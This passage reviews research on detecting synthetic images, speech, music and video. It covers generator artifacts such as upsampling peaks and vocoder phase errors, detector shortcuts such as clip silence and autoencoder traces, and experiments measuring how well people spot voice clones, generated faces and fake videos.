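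Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, also leave grids. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, used a denoising program to remove the visible content from 1,000 pictures per generator, then averaged the spectra of what remained. Some of the generators were latent diffusion models, which build a small internal picture and then enlarge it. Two with an enlargement factor of 4, trained on different photographs, showed peaks at multiples of 1/4. A third, with a factor of 8, showed peaks at multiples of 1/8. The study compared existing models and was not a controlled experiment, but the match between peaks and enlargement factors is unlikely to be chance.

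Generators also change the slope of the spectrum, which zero insertion does not fully explain. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Frank and colleagues found too much power at high frequencies in StyleGAN's faces. Corvi and colleagues found that real pictures mostly follow the expected slope closely, while pictures from both GANs and diffusion models deviate from it, especially along diagonals, and often have too little power at middle frequencies. The deviation seems to reflect a failure to learn fine detail. In one collection of faces, some generators matched the real slope well, but that collection had been interpolated, which removes the fine detail that distinguishes real pictures from generated ones.

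Training data can also leave traces. Corvi and colleagues examined a diffusion model trained only on JPEG files, and its images had the 8-by-8-pixel grid of JPEG compression even before anyone saved them as JPEGs. The claim that training data does not matter applies to the peaks that upsampling produces, but not to every regularity in a generated file.

### Phase in synthetic speech

Generated speech also has traces in the phases of its frequency components. Many speech generators pass their vocoder a mel spectrogram, which leaves out phase, so the vocoder has to supply the phase values.

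Phase values must be consistent over time and across frequencies. A steady 205 Hz tone completes 2.05 cycles in ten milliseconds, so its phase must advance by 18 degrees (a twentieth of a cycle) between slices that far apart. When the vocal folds close abruptly, they excite all the harmonics of the voice at once, which ties the phases of those harmonics together. A vocoder that estimates each phase slightly wrong breaks these relations, even if the strength of every frequency is right.

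Negroni, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, trace degraded phase to three vocoder designs. Some vocoders calculate phase from the strengths of the frequencies, using a fixed rule called minimum phase that real speech does not follow exactly. Some never represent phase explicitly, so it depends on the waveform they generate. Others predict phase with a network that makes errors. The problem has persisted through several generations of vocoders. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseGAN*, still call accurate phase the main challenge for neural vocoders, though they have an interest in saying so because they propose a remedy.

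In an older experiment, AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid measured the relations between phases directly (*Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis*, 2019). They took frequencies in threes, such as 300, 500 and 800 Hz, where the third is the sum of the first two. They added the phases of the first two, subtracted the phase of the third, and checked whether the result stayed the same from one segment of a recording to the next. It was generally steadier in synthetic speech than in human speech. A classifier that used eight summary numbers per recording reached an area under the curve of 0.99. The human speech came from only 100 recordings of nine people, all from podcasts, so part of that score may reflect how podcasts sound.

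AlBadawy and colleagues also tested the cause in WaveNet, which generates speech one sample at a time. They set a single filter weight to zero in one of its 24 layers, which cuts some of the links between distant samples. The more links they cut, the closer the strength of the correlations came to that of human speech, but the phase values hardly changed. They rightly call this result preliminary, because damaging a network also changes many other features of its output.

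### How far this holds for current speech generators

The upsampling theory predicts the frequencies at which peaks can appear. Liu and Liu checked some of these predictions on recent systems by marking the predicted frequencies on the spectra of the layers' outputs. For example, the voice-cloning system OpenVoice V2 produces 22,050 samples per second, using upsampling layers with strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2. Its third layer therefore receives 5,512.5 values per second, so the theory allows a peak at 5,512.5 Hz.

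CosyVoice2 is a better test of how widely the theory applies, because its last stage has no deconvolution. It predicts the spectra of short overlapping slices and converts each back into sound with an inverse Fourier transform. The slices are 16 samples long and start every 4 samples, which at 24,000 Hz makes 6,000 slices a second. Any part of the slices that stays constant repeats 6,000 times a second, producing a peak at 6,000 Hz. An earlier upsampling layer leaves a ripple at 2,000 Hz, whose mirrored copy should appear at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000, or 10,000 Hz. The narrow peaks that Liu and Liu found in 200 finished recordings are at those frequencies. Any decoder that repeats the same operation at a fixed interval, even without deconvolution, can therefore leave peaks at multiples of the repetition rate.

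The heights are much less predictable. Negroni and colleagues trained one small detector per artefact, using only real speech and copies with that artefact added. Their phase detector responded to many systems in two newer collections of synthetic speech. Their steady-tone detector responded to only a few, mainly those built on the speech toolkit Toucan in one collection and on the vocoder WaveGlow in the other. However, the tone detector was trained on one or two strong added resonances, so it may have missed the faint, many-peaked combs that the theory predicts.

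In *GRIDEX*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness with a different method. They took real recordings that other researchers had run through four vocoders, divided each spectrogram into 16 cells and marked the three that had changed most. For HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow, two recordings typically shared two of their three cells. For two vocoders of another type, they shared closer to one of the three, only modestly more than chance. A 16-cell grid is far too coarse to show individual peaks, but the result suggests that some vocoders change speech in much more consistent places than others.

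Liu and Liu's own detector, which combines peak measurements with general descriptions of the sound, also varied in accuracy. When they left each of seven speech generators out of the training data in turn, the equal error rate on the missing generator was 0.014% for CosyVoice, an earlier relative of CosyVoice2, and 6.747% for MeloTTS.

Another problem is that the traces come from the decoder, which can process a real recording as easily as an invented one. The first test of the music detector relied on this, using real music for its "synthetic" tracks. In *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the genuine recordings in a standard speech collection through neural codecs and kept the label "real". Several leading detectors then did markedly worse, and DAC was the only codec that did little harm. If telephone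 or messaging services adopt neural codecs, genuine calls will carry these traces too, and a peak in the spectrum will be evidence of a neural decoder but not of a fake.

### Which generators would escape

The most direct way to avoid the peaks when upsampling is to insert the zeros and then apply a long, sharp low-pass filter that removes everything above the original signal's range, a method audio engineers have long known. Gu and colleagues built vocoders and codecs this way and compared their upsampling step with the alternatives. They passed pure and complex test tones through each one and measured the unwanted copies relative to the wanted sound, so lower figures are better. The middle column follows from the arithmetic above.

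| Upsampling method | Copies of the 0 Hz component | Unwanted copies, average |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution, random weights | Yes, unless the sums are equal | −21.7 dB |
| Repeating the nearest value | None | −25.9 dB |
| Linear interpolation | None | −48.1 dB |
| Zeros, then a sharp filter | Almost none | −53.9 dB |

Two of the sources disagree about interpolation. Gu and colleagues are right that it removes the copies of the 0 Hz component, because interpolating between identical values gives the same value again. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* treats linear interpolation as zero insertion plus one more filter and concludes that the paper's results remain unchanged. Interpolation does still leave faint copies of the other frequency components, and the next layer's constant can create new peaks if that layer uses deconvolution. The table's first row comes from a layer with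 random weights, and a trained one would probably do better.

Even the sharp-filter design may leave a trace. It fills the empty upper band with a noise-like signal made from a zero-inserted version of an early layer's output. By the argument above, that signal contains copies, so a weak comb might survive.

Developers have a reason to adopt such designs apart from any wish to evade detectors, which is better sound. Listeners rated singing from the larger of Gu and colleagues' vocoders at about 70 out of 100, compared with 56 for a much smaller HiFi-GAN. If developers keep adopting these designs for their sound, the peaks will fade as a side effect.

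Removing the trace during training has proved harder. In 2020, Frank and colleagues tried adding a penalty for unnatural spectra to GAN training, and also tried a second discriminator that judged only spectra. Each addition was either too weak to matter or so strong that training collapsed. Newer training methods may do better.

Other designs avoid the output-stage upsampling that causes the comb. A system that joins snippets of recorded speech has no neural decoder and should leave no comb, though it can leave jumps in pitch at the joins. WaveNet generates samples directly at the final rate, so its output stage does no upsampling. Negroni and colleagues' tone detector still identified a WaveNet-based system with an area under the curve of 0.85, possibly because WaveNet is usually conditioned on a lower-rate signal that other layers upsample first.

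## Which cues automated detectors use

A detector can miss traces that a generator leaves, and it can score well using cues unrelated to generation. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers remove or alter part of the signal and see whether the detector's score changes. Filtering only the test clips shows what a trained detector relies on, but the detector may fail simply because the filtered sound is unlike anything in its training data. Training a new detector on filtered clips shows which parts of the signal carry usable evidence, but the original detector may use different parts.

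### Frequency bands in speech

In Zhang and colleagues' filtering test, which altered only the test clips, RawNet3 began to lose accuracy on real speech at a cut-off of 4,000 Hz but on fake speech only at 6,000 Hz. Between those cut-offs, it called more real clips fake but still caught the fakes. A detector that had simply become more likely to call any clip fake would give the same result, so the test does not show that sound between 4,000 and 6,000 Hz had helped RawNet3 tell real clips from fakes.

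To show that a detector needs high frequencies, researchers have to remove them. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they damaged the clips in 24 ways. Accuracy fell most when they lowered the sampling rate and raised it again, which deletes high frequencies but also adds distortion. They also argue that low frequencies alone carry too little information to train an effective detector.

An earlier paper, *Towards Frequency Band Explainability in Synthetic Speech Detection*, suggests the opposite. Salvi, Bestagini and Tubaro used speech from ASVspoof 2019, part of a series of public contests in detecting fake speech. They trained one copy of a neural network on the full spectrum and five more on separate 1,600 Hz slices. The area under the curve was 0.76 for the full spectrum, 0.86 for the lowest slice, 0.79 for the highest and 0.62 to 0.72 for the middle slices. Another detector,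 RawNet2, also did better on the lowest slice alone (0.98) than on the full spectrum (0.95). Both detectors probably did worse on the full spectrum because they had learned patterns in the other bands that do not carry over to new generators.

The best band also depended on which system generated the fakes. For one of the 13 test systems, the full-spectrum network caught 30% of the fakes, while the network using only the lowest band caught 87%. For another, the lowest-band network caught 63% and the highest-band network caught all of them.

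*Listening Between the Lines* (Salvi, Balcha and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, wrongly cites this work as showing that the band above 6,000 Hz matters most and contains no speech. The lowest band did best, and consonants such as /s/ have plenty of energy above 6,000 Hz. The follow-up's own experiment is still informative. A program split each clip into speech and background, and RawNet2 was trained separately on the whole clip, the speech and the background. The area under the curve was 0.87 for the whole clip, 0.86 for the speech and 0.93 for the background. With a different splitting program, the background's lead was smaller, at 0.90 against 0.89 for the speech.

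The background detector also did better on some unfamiliar material, with balanced accuracy of 71% and 69% on two other collections, compared with 53% on both for the whole-clip detector. But MP3 compression reduced its accuracy by 15% and did not harm the speech-only detector. "Background" means whatever the splitting program left over, which may include faint remains of the voice. The 2023 experiment trimmed silence from the clips, but the 2024 paper describes no such step, which matters a great deal with this dataset (see the discussion of silence below).

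*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, from October 2026, tested four newer detectors on mixtures of speech and background sound, either of which could be real or fake. Detectors of this type usually combine an encoder, a large network already trained on other recordings, with a small classifier. One detector used XLS-R, an encoder trained on speech in many languages, and another used the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. The other two used Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound through a Whisper encoder, and differed in how they produced their answer. The researchers removed one of six frequency bands at a time from the test clips. These are some of the equal error rates, in per cent, when only the speech was fake:

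| Detector | Unfiltered | Without 0–800 Hz | Without 7,200–8,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 21.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| Whisper | 23.2 | 26.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, classifier | 23.7 | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, written answer | 23.3 | 25.6 | 21.3 |

The equal error rate is calculated with a new threshold each time, so a shift in a detector's bias toward answering "real" or "fake" cannot explain these figures. The XLS-R result is solid, since the three training runs differed by only about half a point. Removing the top band hurt the Whisper detector most, but the difference from removing the lowest band is smaller than the variation between runs.

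The researchers conclude that the encoder determines where a detector finds its evidence. Their table only partly supports this, because both Qwen2-Audio detectors contain a Whisper encoder and did slightly better without the top band. The unfiltered error rates are also high because one podcast-style generator, absent from the training data, produced error rates of 37% to 50%, against 3% to 10% for the other two sources of fake speech. The filtered results are not split by generator, so much of the XLS-R detector's loss may come from this source. When only the background sound was fake, all four detectors depended most on the top band.

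Some researchers think detectors make too little use of high frequencies. Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026), in *SONAR*, report that in real speech, energy below 4,000 Hz and energy between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.6. In fakes the correlation is near zero or negative. They gave an XLS-R detector a second branch for high frequencies. This detector's equal error rate averaged 6.8% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, compared with 10.5% for a similar detector without the branch. But the second branch has its own XLS-R encoder, so some of the gain may come from the larger network.

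Zhang and colleagues' criticism that detectors rely on high frequencies can apply to RawNet3 while Hidekel and colleagues' criticism applies to XLS-R detectors. The October study also found that the XLS-R detector relied on low frequencies for fake speech.

Loudness may matter as much as frequency in detecting fake speech. In *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, presented at a 2026 security conference, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared real clips with vocoder copies of the same sentences. The spectrograms were similar overall, but in the faintest parts the number of points at a given loudness could differ more than twofold. Fakes usually lacked faint detail, especially between 5,000 and 7,000 Hz. Vocoder training mostly penalises errors according to their size, so errors in quiet sounds have little effect on it. Listeners are also least likely to notice these errors. The comparison shows where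 real and fake speech differ, but a given detector may not use those differences.

### One encoder, three kinds of evidence

Detectors with the same encoder and training data can still differ. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) combined the encoder WavLM with three classifiers and trained them on ASVspoof 5, a later dataset in the contest series. The equal error rates were 4.1% with AASIST, 5.3% with CA-MHFA and 4.0% with SLS.

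The researchers used integrated gradients to locate the evidence in a clip. This method moves in small steps from the encoder's average output for real speech to its output for the clip, adding up how much each 20-millisecond slice contributes to the score. Three researchers then examined the slices that contributed most in 100 clips and labelled what they contained.

AASIST responded mostly to non-speech regions, such as unusually clean silence or an abrupt change in background noise. CA-MHFA responded to brief distortions within phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and particularly to "s" sounds. SLS responded to breaks in continuity: word endings without natural reverberation, sudden cuts and missing frequency bands. A natural-sounding breath often moved all three detectors towards classifying the audio as real.

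These labels depend on the judgement of three people, so the team also altered the suspected cues. They replaced AASIST's input for non-speech frames with something close to the average for real silence. With the threshold unchanged, AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fakes as real. However, its equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, because the alteration pushed nearly all the scores towards "real" while leaving their order almost intact. In signal detection terms, the alteration greatly shifted the criterion but hardly changed sensitivity.

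Smoothing over the loudest phonemes raised AASIST's equal error rate much more, to 17.8%. Staněk and colleagues explain that AASIST treated the smoothing itself as a sign of fakery. But AASIST accepted 22.4% of fakes and rejected only 8.7% of real clips, whereas their explanation implies that most of the new errors should be real clips classified as fake. The evidence that AASIST mainly uses non-speech regions therefore comes more from the labelling than from the alterations. Neither alteration changed CA-MHFA's equal error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is consistent with a detector that ignores silence. This result is weak evidence about "s" sounds, which are usually quieter than vowels and so may have escaped the smoothing.

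All three detectors did badly on heavily compressed audio, which accounted for most of their confident errors. They often classified real speech as fake when a low-quality telephone or internet codec had flattened its loudness. When the team imitated this flattening by reducing the loudness range of every clip, equal error rates rose to between 6.8% and 7.7%, and most of the extra errors were real clips classified as fake. This shared weakness may explain why combining the three scores lowered the equal error rate only to 3.8%, from 4.0% for SLS alone.

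### Shortcuts

Clean silence might be a sign of synthesis, or it might only reflect how the dataset was built. A shortcut is a cue that distinguishes real from synthetic media in a dataset but not in the world. The best-known example in this field is the silence at the ends of clips in ASVspoof 2019.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the real clips they studied had longer silences at the beginning and end than most of the fakes. Developers often trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech generators, so the output has little of it. A small network given only the length of each clip's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. Trimming the silence from the test clips raised another detector's rate from 7.4% to 35.3%, and training RawNet2 on trimmed clips raised its rate from 3.6% to 15.5%.

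Silence can also be legitimate evidence because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a pause in a real recording contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a generator may imitate badly. The length of the pause is the problem, since anyone can change it with an editing program. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already warned of a similar problem with models trained on the contest's recordings of replayed speech.

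Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, define a shortcut more exactly. They distinguish traces inherent in synthesis, which they call Z, from traces of incidental processing choices, which they call C. A vocoder's phase errors belong to Z, and the amount of silence at the ends belongs to C. A detector has a shortcut if two conditions hold:

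- In the training data, C is statistically associated with the label "real" or "fake".
- The detector's internal representation of a clip still depends on C when Z is held constant.

A poor telephone line that degrades both real and fake speech does not meet the first condition. It makes detection harder, but the detector has not learned the wrong cue.

To test for the silence shortcut, the researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of the test clips. One detector's score on a weighted measure of errors rose at least 44-fold in every version, though from a very low starting point. A second detector's score rose at most 2.4-fold, but it made many more errors to begin with. The detectors take in only about four seconds of each clip, so silence at the beginning may leave almost no speech to judge. The versions with silence at the end are therefore better evidence.

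More training data does not necessarily remove a shortcut. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed silence from their test clips, but the training clips still differ in silence and loudness. When Rubio and colleagues added these training clips to the 2019 data, the association between silence and the label became stronger. The detectors that Staněk and colleagues tested were trained on the ASVspoof 5 training clips, so AASIST's response to silence may be partly a shortcut too.

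The effect has persisted through several generations of detectors. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of WavLM's 12 layers, using the 2019 data. Trimming silence from only the test clips raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The effect varied by generator and was slightly negative for one. Training on trimmed clips improved the classifiers for three of the layers on In-the-Wild, which contains recordings from outside the laboratory, even when the test clips still had their silence.

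Video datasets have similar faults. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, ranked clips by file size per second alone. The ranking separated real clips from fake ones with an area under the curve of 0.91 on a dataset of more than a million videos and 0.86 on another, FakeAVCeleb. On a third dataset it was 0.50, which is chance. Nobody has shown that detectors use this cue. They work on the decoded frames and sound, and the differences in file size may not survive decoding.

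Researchers usually expose a shortcut by testing a detector on a second dataset, but that could fail here because the first two datasets appear to share one. A simple classifier that learned from file size and duration in either dataset did about as well on the other. Some shortcuts may also affect certain people more than others. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) investigates whether video detectors give real people higher fake scores when they are not speaking, because their mouths move less.

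### The altered region or the whole picture

Some traces left by a generator do not show what it invented. Inpainting, for example, replaces a chosen part of a photograph with generated content. Most inpainting tools use latent diffusion, in which a pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses the whole photograph and then restores it. The restored picture has less fine noise and differs slightly from the original everywhere, even in areas the user did not choose to replace.

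Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors respond to the altered region or to this trace across the whole picture. They took 30,000 photographs and inpainted part of each. They then made a second version, copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the altered region. The generated content is identical in both versions. Accuracy was measured on equal numbers of real and edited pictures:

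| Detector | Standard inpainting | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

B-Free, a detector designed to avoid dataset biases, did best, but its accuracy fell to 56% on pictures where the altered region covered a fifth of the area or less. These pictures made up about three-quarters of the set.

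Pasting original pixels around generated ones might have confused the detectors, so the team varied the edited region and the background separately. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of real photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder. It flagged 88% of images with real content in the edited region and an autoencoded background, and 11% of images with generated content on an original background. The autoencoder's trace in the background evidently caused most of the detections. Several common editing tools can already preserve the original background, so this matters outside the laboratory.

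The altered regions contain some evidence. Given only those regions, Corvi2023 was right about 75% of the time for both versions. Nebioglu and colleagues also trained new detectors on pictures with the original background restored. The best reached 75%, compared with 98% for the same design trained and tested on standard inpainting.

They call this reliance on the background shortcut learning, but it probably doesn't meet Rubio and colleagues' definition, because the trace is inherent in this method of generation. The trace is good evidence that a file has passed through an autoencoder but poor evidence that its content is invented. Neural audio codecs create the same problem when they process genuine speech.

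The study also showed pictures one at a time to 153 people, who said whether each was real or AI-edited. They correctly judged 71.6% of the real pictures, 63.8% of the standard inpainted ones and 56.2% of those with the original background restored. Their d', a measure of how well they told real pictures from edited ones, was 0.92 for standard inpainting and 0.73 when the background was restored.

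In the last condition, participants flagged 56.2% of the edited pictures and 28.4% of the real ones, which gives a d' of 0.73 and an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.70. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that people were close to guessing, because 56.2% is only 6.2 points above chance, but this overlooks that people flagged real pictures only about half as often as edited ones. On pictures with the original background restored, the AUC was 0.52 for Corvi2023, 0.58 and 0.59 for the two commercial detectors, and 0.87 for B-Free. On standard inpainting, the commercial detectors were far ahead of people, at 0.92 and 0.94 against about 0.74. The comparison between people and detectors is rough, because the detector figures do not come specifically from the pictures that people saw.

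Restoring the background lowered people's accuracy by 15.5 points on portraits and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on indoor scenes. This is probably because the autoencoder visibly distorts facial details outside the edited region, such as an eye when the user has edited only the nose. On portraits, then, people too were probably relying partly on these distortions.

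## Experiments on what listeners and viewers notice

Researchers have also tested people on speech, music, photographs and video without comparing their performance to a detector's. In most of these experiments, participants know that some items are synthetic and judge, one item at a time, whether each is.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the Biden robocall. They played 40 clips, half of them real, to each of 300 listeners, who correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. These rates give a d' of about 0.73, with little bias towards either answer.

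A separate group of 304 people, who were not told that some voices were synthetic, heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking. When the pair was a real voice and its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two real people with similar voices. A clone can therefore sound slightly artificial to someone who is checking and still pass for the person it imitates.

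The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners and 25 clips, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech, 76.7% for unscripted speech, and 83.3% for clips with both. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The advice is plausible, but the follow-up was small and could not fully separate the effect of unscripted speech from that of clip length.

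Listeners did much worse in another experiment with the same cloning tool. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 human recordings, clones of the same 40 speakers, and 40 generic voices, which ElevenLabs software designs for a chosen sex, age and accent without copying anyone. Three groups of 50 people heard different mixtures. These are the shares of each kind that they called human:

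| Synthetic voices in the test | Human recordings | Clones | Generic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic only | 81% | not played | 41% |
| Clones only | 62% | 58% | not played |
| Both | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners' d' for clones was 0.10 when clones were the only synthetic voices and 0.13 in the mixed test. Generic voices were much easier to spot. The paper reports a d' of 2.93 for them in the mixed test, but the rates in its table imply about 0.9. All three tests used the same human recordings, yet listeners accepted 81% of them as real when the fakes were weak and only 62% when the fakes were good. How often people recognise a real voice therefore depends partly on the other voices in the test.

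Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reused the human recordings and clones in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, testing 172 people aged 18 to 30. The participants got 54.0% right, with an average d' of 0.20.

The gap between these results and Barrington and colleagues' 0.73 probably comes from differences in the recordings. Lavan and colleagues edited breaths, pauses and background noise out of both the real and the cloned speech. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded themselves, some talking freely, and the team removed only the silence at the ends. Listeners unanimously classified six of these recordings correctly. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Much of the listeners' success may have come from such noises and hesitations in the real recordings, which a forger could imitate.

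### Finding the synthetic part of a recording

A yes/no answer does not show where in a clip a listener heard something wrong. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 native English speakers to act as social-media moderators and mark any stretch of speech that sounded artificial. Each heard 20 clips of more than ten seconds, with faint everyday background sound. Five clips were real, five were fully synthetic, and ten were real clips with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. Listeners could replay a clip as often as they liked. To score the marks, the researchers cut each clip into slices of 0.2 seconds:

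| Speech | Share of slices that listeners marked |
|---|---|
| Real clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Real parts of spliced clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of spliced clips | 29.3% |

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe detection of fully synthetic speech as below chance, but listeners marked it more than twice as often as real speech. The marking rates for synthetic and real speech give a d' of about 0.4, which is poor but better than chance, and a c of about 1.6, which means listeners were extremely reluctant to mark anything. When the researchers pooled everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classified as partly synthetic and four of the five real clips as real, so the group noticed something wrong with the synthetic clips but badly underestimated how much of them was synthetic.

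Listeners found synthetic passages more easily next to real speech, probably because they could compare the two. They also made more false marks on the real parts of those clips. Some of these may come from the scoring, which allows a margin of 0.2 seconds around every mark and so includes neighbouring real speech.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also tested whether context affects detection. They told some listeners that the clips came from a promising new technology and others that they came from an attacker, and they showed pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip. In a random half of the trials, a label said that the clip came from a verified source. None of this reliably changed accuracy, but the listeners were already searching for fakes, so the result is weak evidence of how such labels would work on a real social network.

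### Music

In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues played listeners pairs of songs, one by human musicians and one made with the music generator Suno that a user had posted on Reddit. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was generated, or that they could not tell. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in an attention check and knew none of the other songs. Each judged four pairs, giving 1,232 answers.

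Two of the four pairs were random combinations from a pool of ten songs. The other two came from a list of ten same-genre pairs that software had rated as sounding very similar. When listeners named one song as generated, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for similar pairs. For similar pairs with lyrics, they were right 75% of the time. These figures leave out the 43% of answers that did not single out one song. If those count as wrong, listeners got 34% of all pairs right.

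Similarity could plausibly help because two similar songs differ mostly in details of performance and production, whereas a metal track and a pop song differ in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. Figueiredo and colleagues say that similarity caused the improvement, but the similar pairs used different songs from the random pairs, and those songs may have been easier to judge. In the statistical model with a separate difficulty level for each pair, the effect of similarity was only borderline (p = 0.10). People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or who already knew about AI music services did better, and older listeners did worse.

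### Photographs and faces

In an online test by Pavão (2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*), 165 people judged whether pictures of men and women were real or AI-generated, in 233 sessions of 20 pictures each. The real photographs came from a large public collection. Pavão gave their captions to the image generator Midjourney and kept the most convincing results. Participants correctly identified 55.8% of the real pictures and 51.8% of the generated ones, for an overall accuracy of 53.8% and a d' of about 0.19.

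The title slightly overstates the result. Average accuracy was nearly four standard errors above 50%, and accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, a wider spread than chance would produce with about 39 answers per picture. Slower answers were also more accurate, perhaps because careful inspection helps, or perhaps only because the more careful participants were better at the task anyway.

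Participants in Ivory and colleagues' experiment saw each face for only 2.75 seconds and still got 65.5% right, with a d' of 0.85, so viewing time does not fully explain the difference in accuracy between experiments. The synthetic faces came from the image generator Adobe Firefly. The choice of generator and the amount of hand-picking probably account for most of the difference.

Some generated faces look more real to people than photographs do. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised 62% of the photographs as real but only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic. They therefore called real faces synthetic nearly twice as often as they did generated ones, which gives a d' of about −0.54. "Indistinguishable" is the wrong word because participants saw a difference between the two sets but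 labelled them the wrong way round.

### Video and the viewer's hearing

Detecting a fake video may depend on which parts of it a person can hear or see. The researchers behind *What I See is What I Hear* tested 80 people in person, including 17 with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve directly. Each participant watched 30 short clips of a person talking, without captions, and could replay them. Fifteen were real, two had only fake sound, four had only a fake picture, and nine had both. The first three columns give the share of fakes that each group caught, and the last gives the share of real clips that it accepted:

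| Group | Fake sound only | Fake picture only | Both fake | Real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing (31 people) | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Hard of hearing (15) | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| Cochlear implant (17) | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 73.3% |
| Deaf (17) | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 66.7% |

Deaf participants flagged 41.2% of the clips in which only the sound was fake, but they also flagged 33.3% of the real clips. The difference was not statistically significant, so they were probably guessing. When the picture was fake too, they did about as well as everyone else.

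The larger problem for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants was false alarms. Together, they and the implant users called 29.7% of real clips fake, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants. This combined group had a d' of 1.47 and a c of −0.20, a lean towards "fake", while hearing participants had a d' of 2.35 and almost no lean.

That d' of 2.35 is far higher than in the voice and picture experiments. Careless selection of clips doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers had thrown out fakes with obvious faults. Viewers may have done better because the researchers made the fakes with freely available software from early 2025, and because viewers could compare sound with picture.

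Detection also varied with the method of forgery. Across all groups, participants caught 88.6% of face swaps and 87.8% of clips with speech generated from text. They caught 81.5% of clips with altered lip movements and 81.5% of clips with voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps its words and timing. The gap between methods was widest among implant users, who caught 90.8% of face swaps but only 77.5% of altered lip movements.

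### The cues people name and the cues that work

Researchers often ask people after a test how they decided. Barrington and colleagues had listeners describe this in their own words, then compared the best and worst fifths of the group. Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they had used each of eight voice cues and eight face cues, then checked which ratings correlated with accuracy. In *What I See is What I Hear*, participants explained each answer as they gave it.

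| Cue | How much people use it | Does it go with right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | The most common answer for voices | No, but people who use it call more voices real |
| Breathing | The second most common answer | Conflicting evidence |
| Background noise | The third most common answer | No |
| Pauses | Common | No |
| Pace of speech | The highest-rated voice cue | Conflicting evidence |
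| Accent | Common when deciding who is speaking | The best listeners mention it more at that task |
| Image quality of faces | The highest-rated face cue | No |
| Smooth skin | The second-highest-rated face cue | Yes |
| Edges around a pasted face | Mentioned for 17% of fake videos | Yes, with some false alarms |

The evidence on breathing conflicts. Barrington and colleagues' worst listeners relied on it as much as on inflection, while Ivory and colleagues found that people who paid attention to it scored slightly higher (p = 0.016). With eight cues to test, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. Ivory and colleagues also took their clips from Lavan and colleagues, who had edited out the breaths, so it is hard to see how listening for them could have helped. The result for smooth skin is stronger (p = 0.004), but it compares people with one another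 and does not show that teaching someone to look at skin would help.

The evidence on pace of speech is also mixed. The best listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment mentioned it more often than the worst, but people who rated it highly in Ivory and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate.

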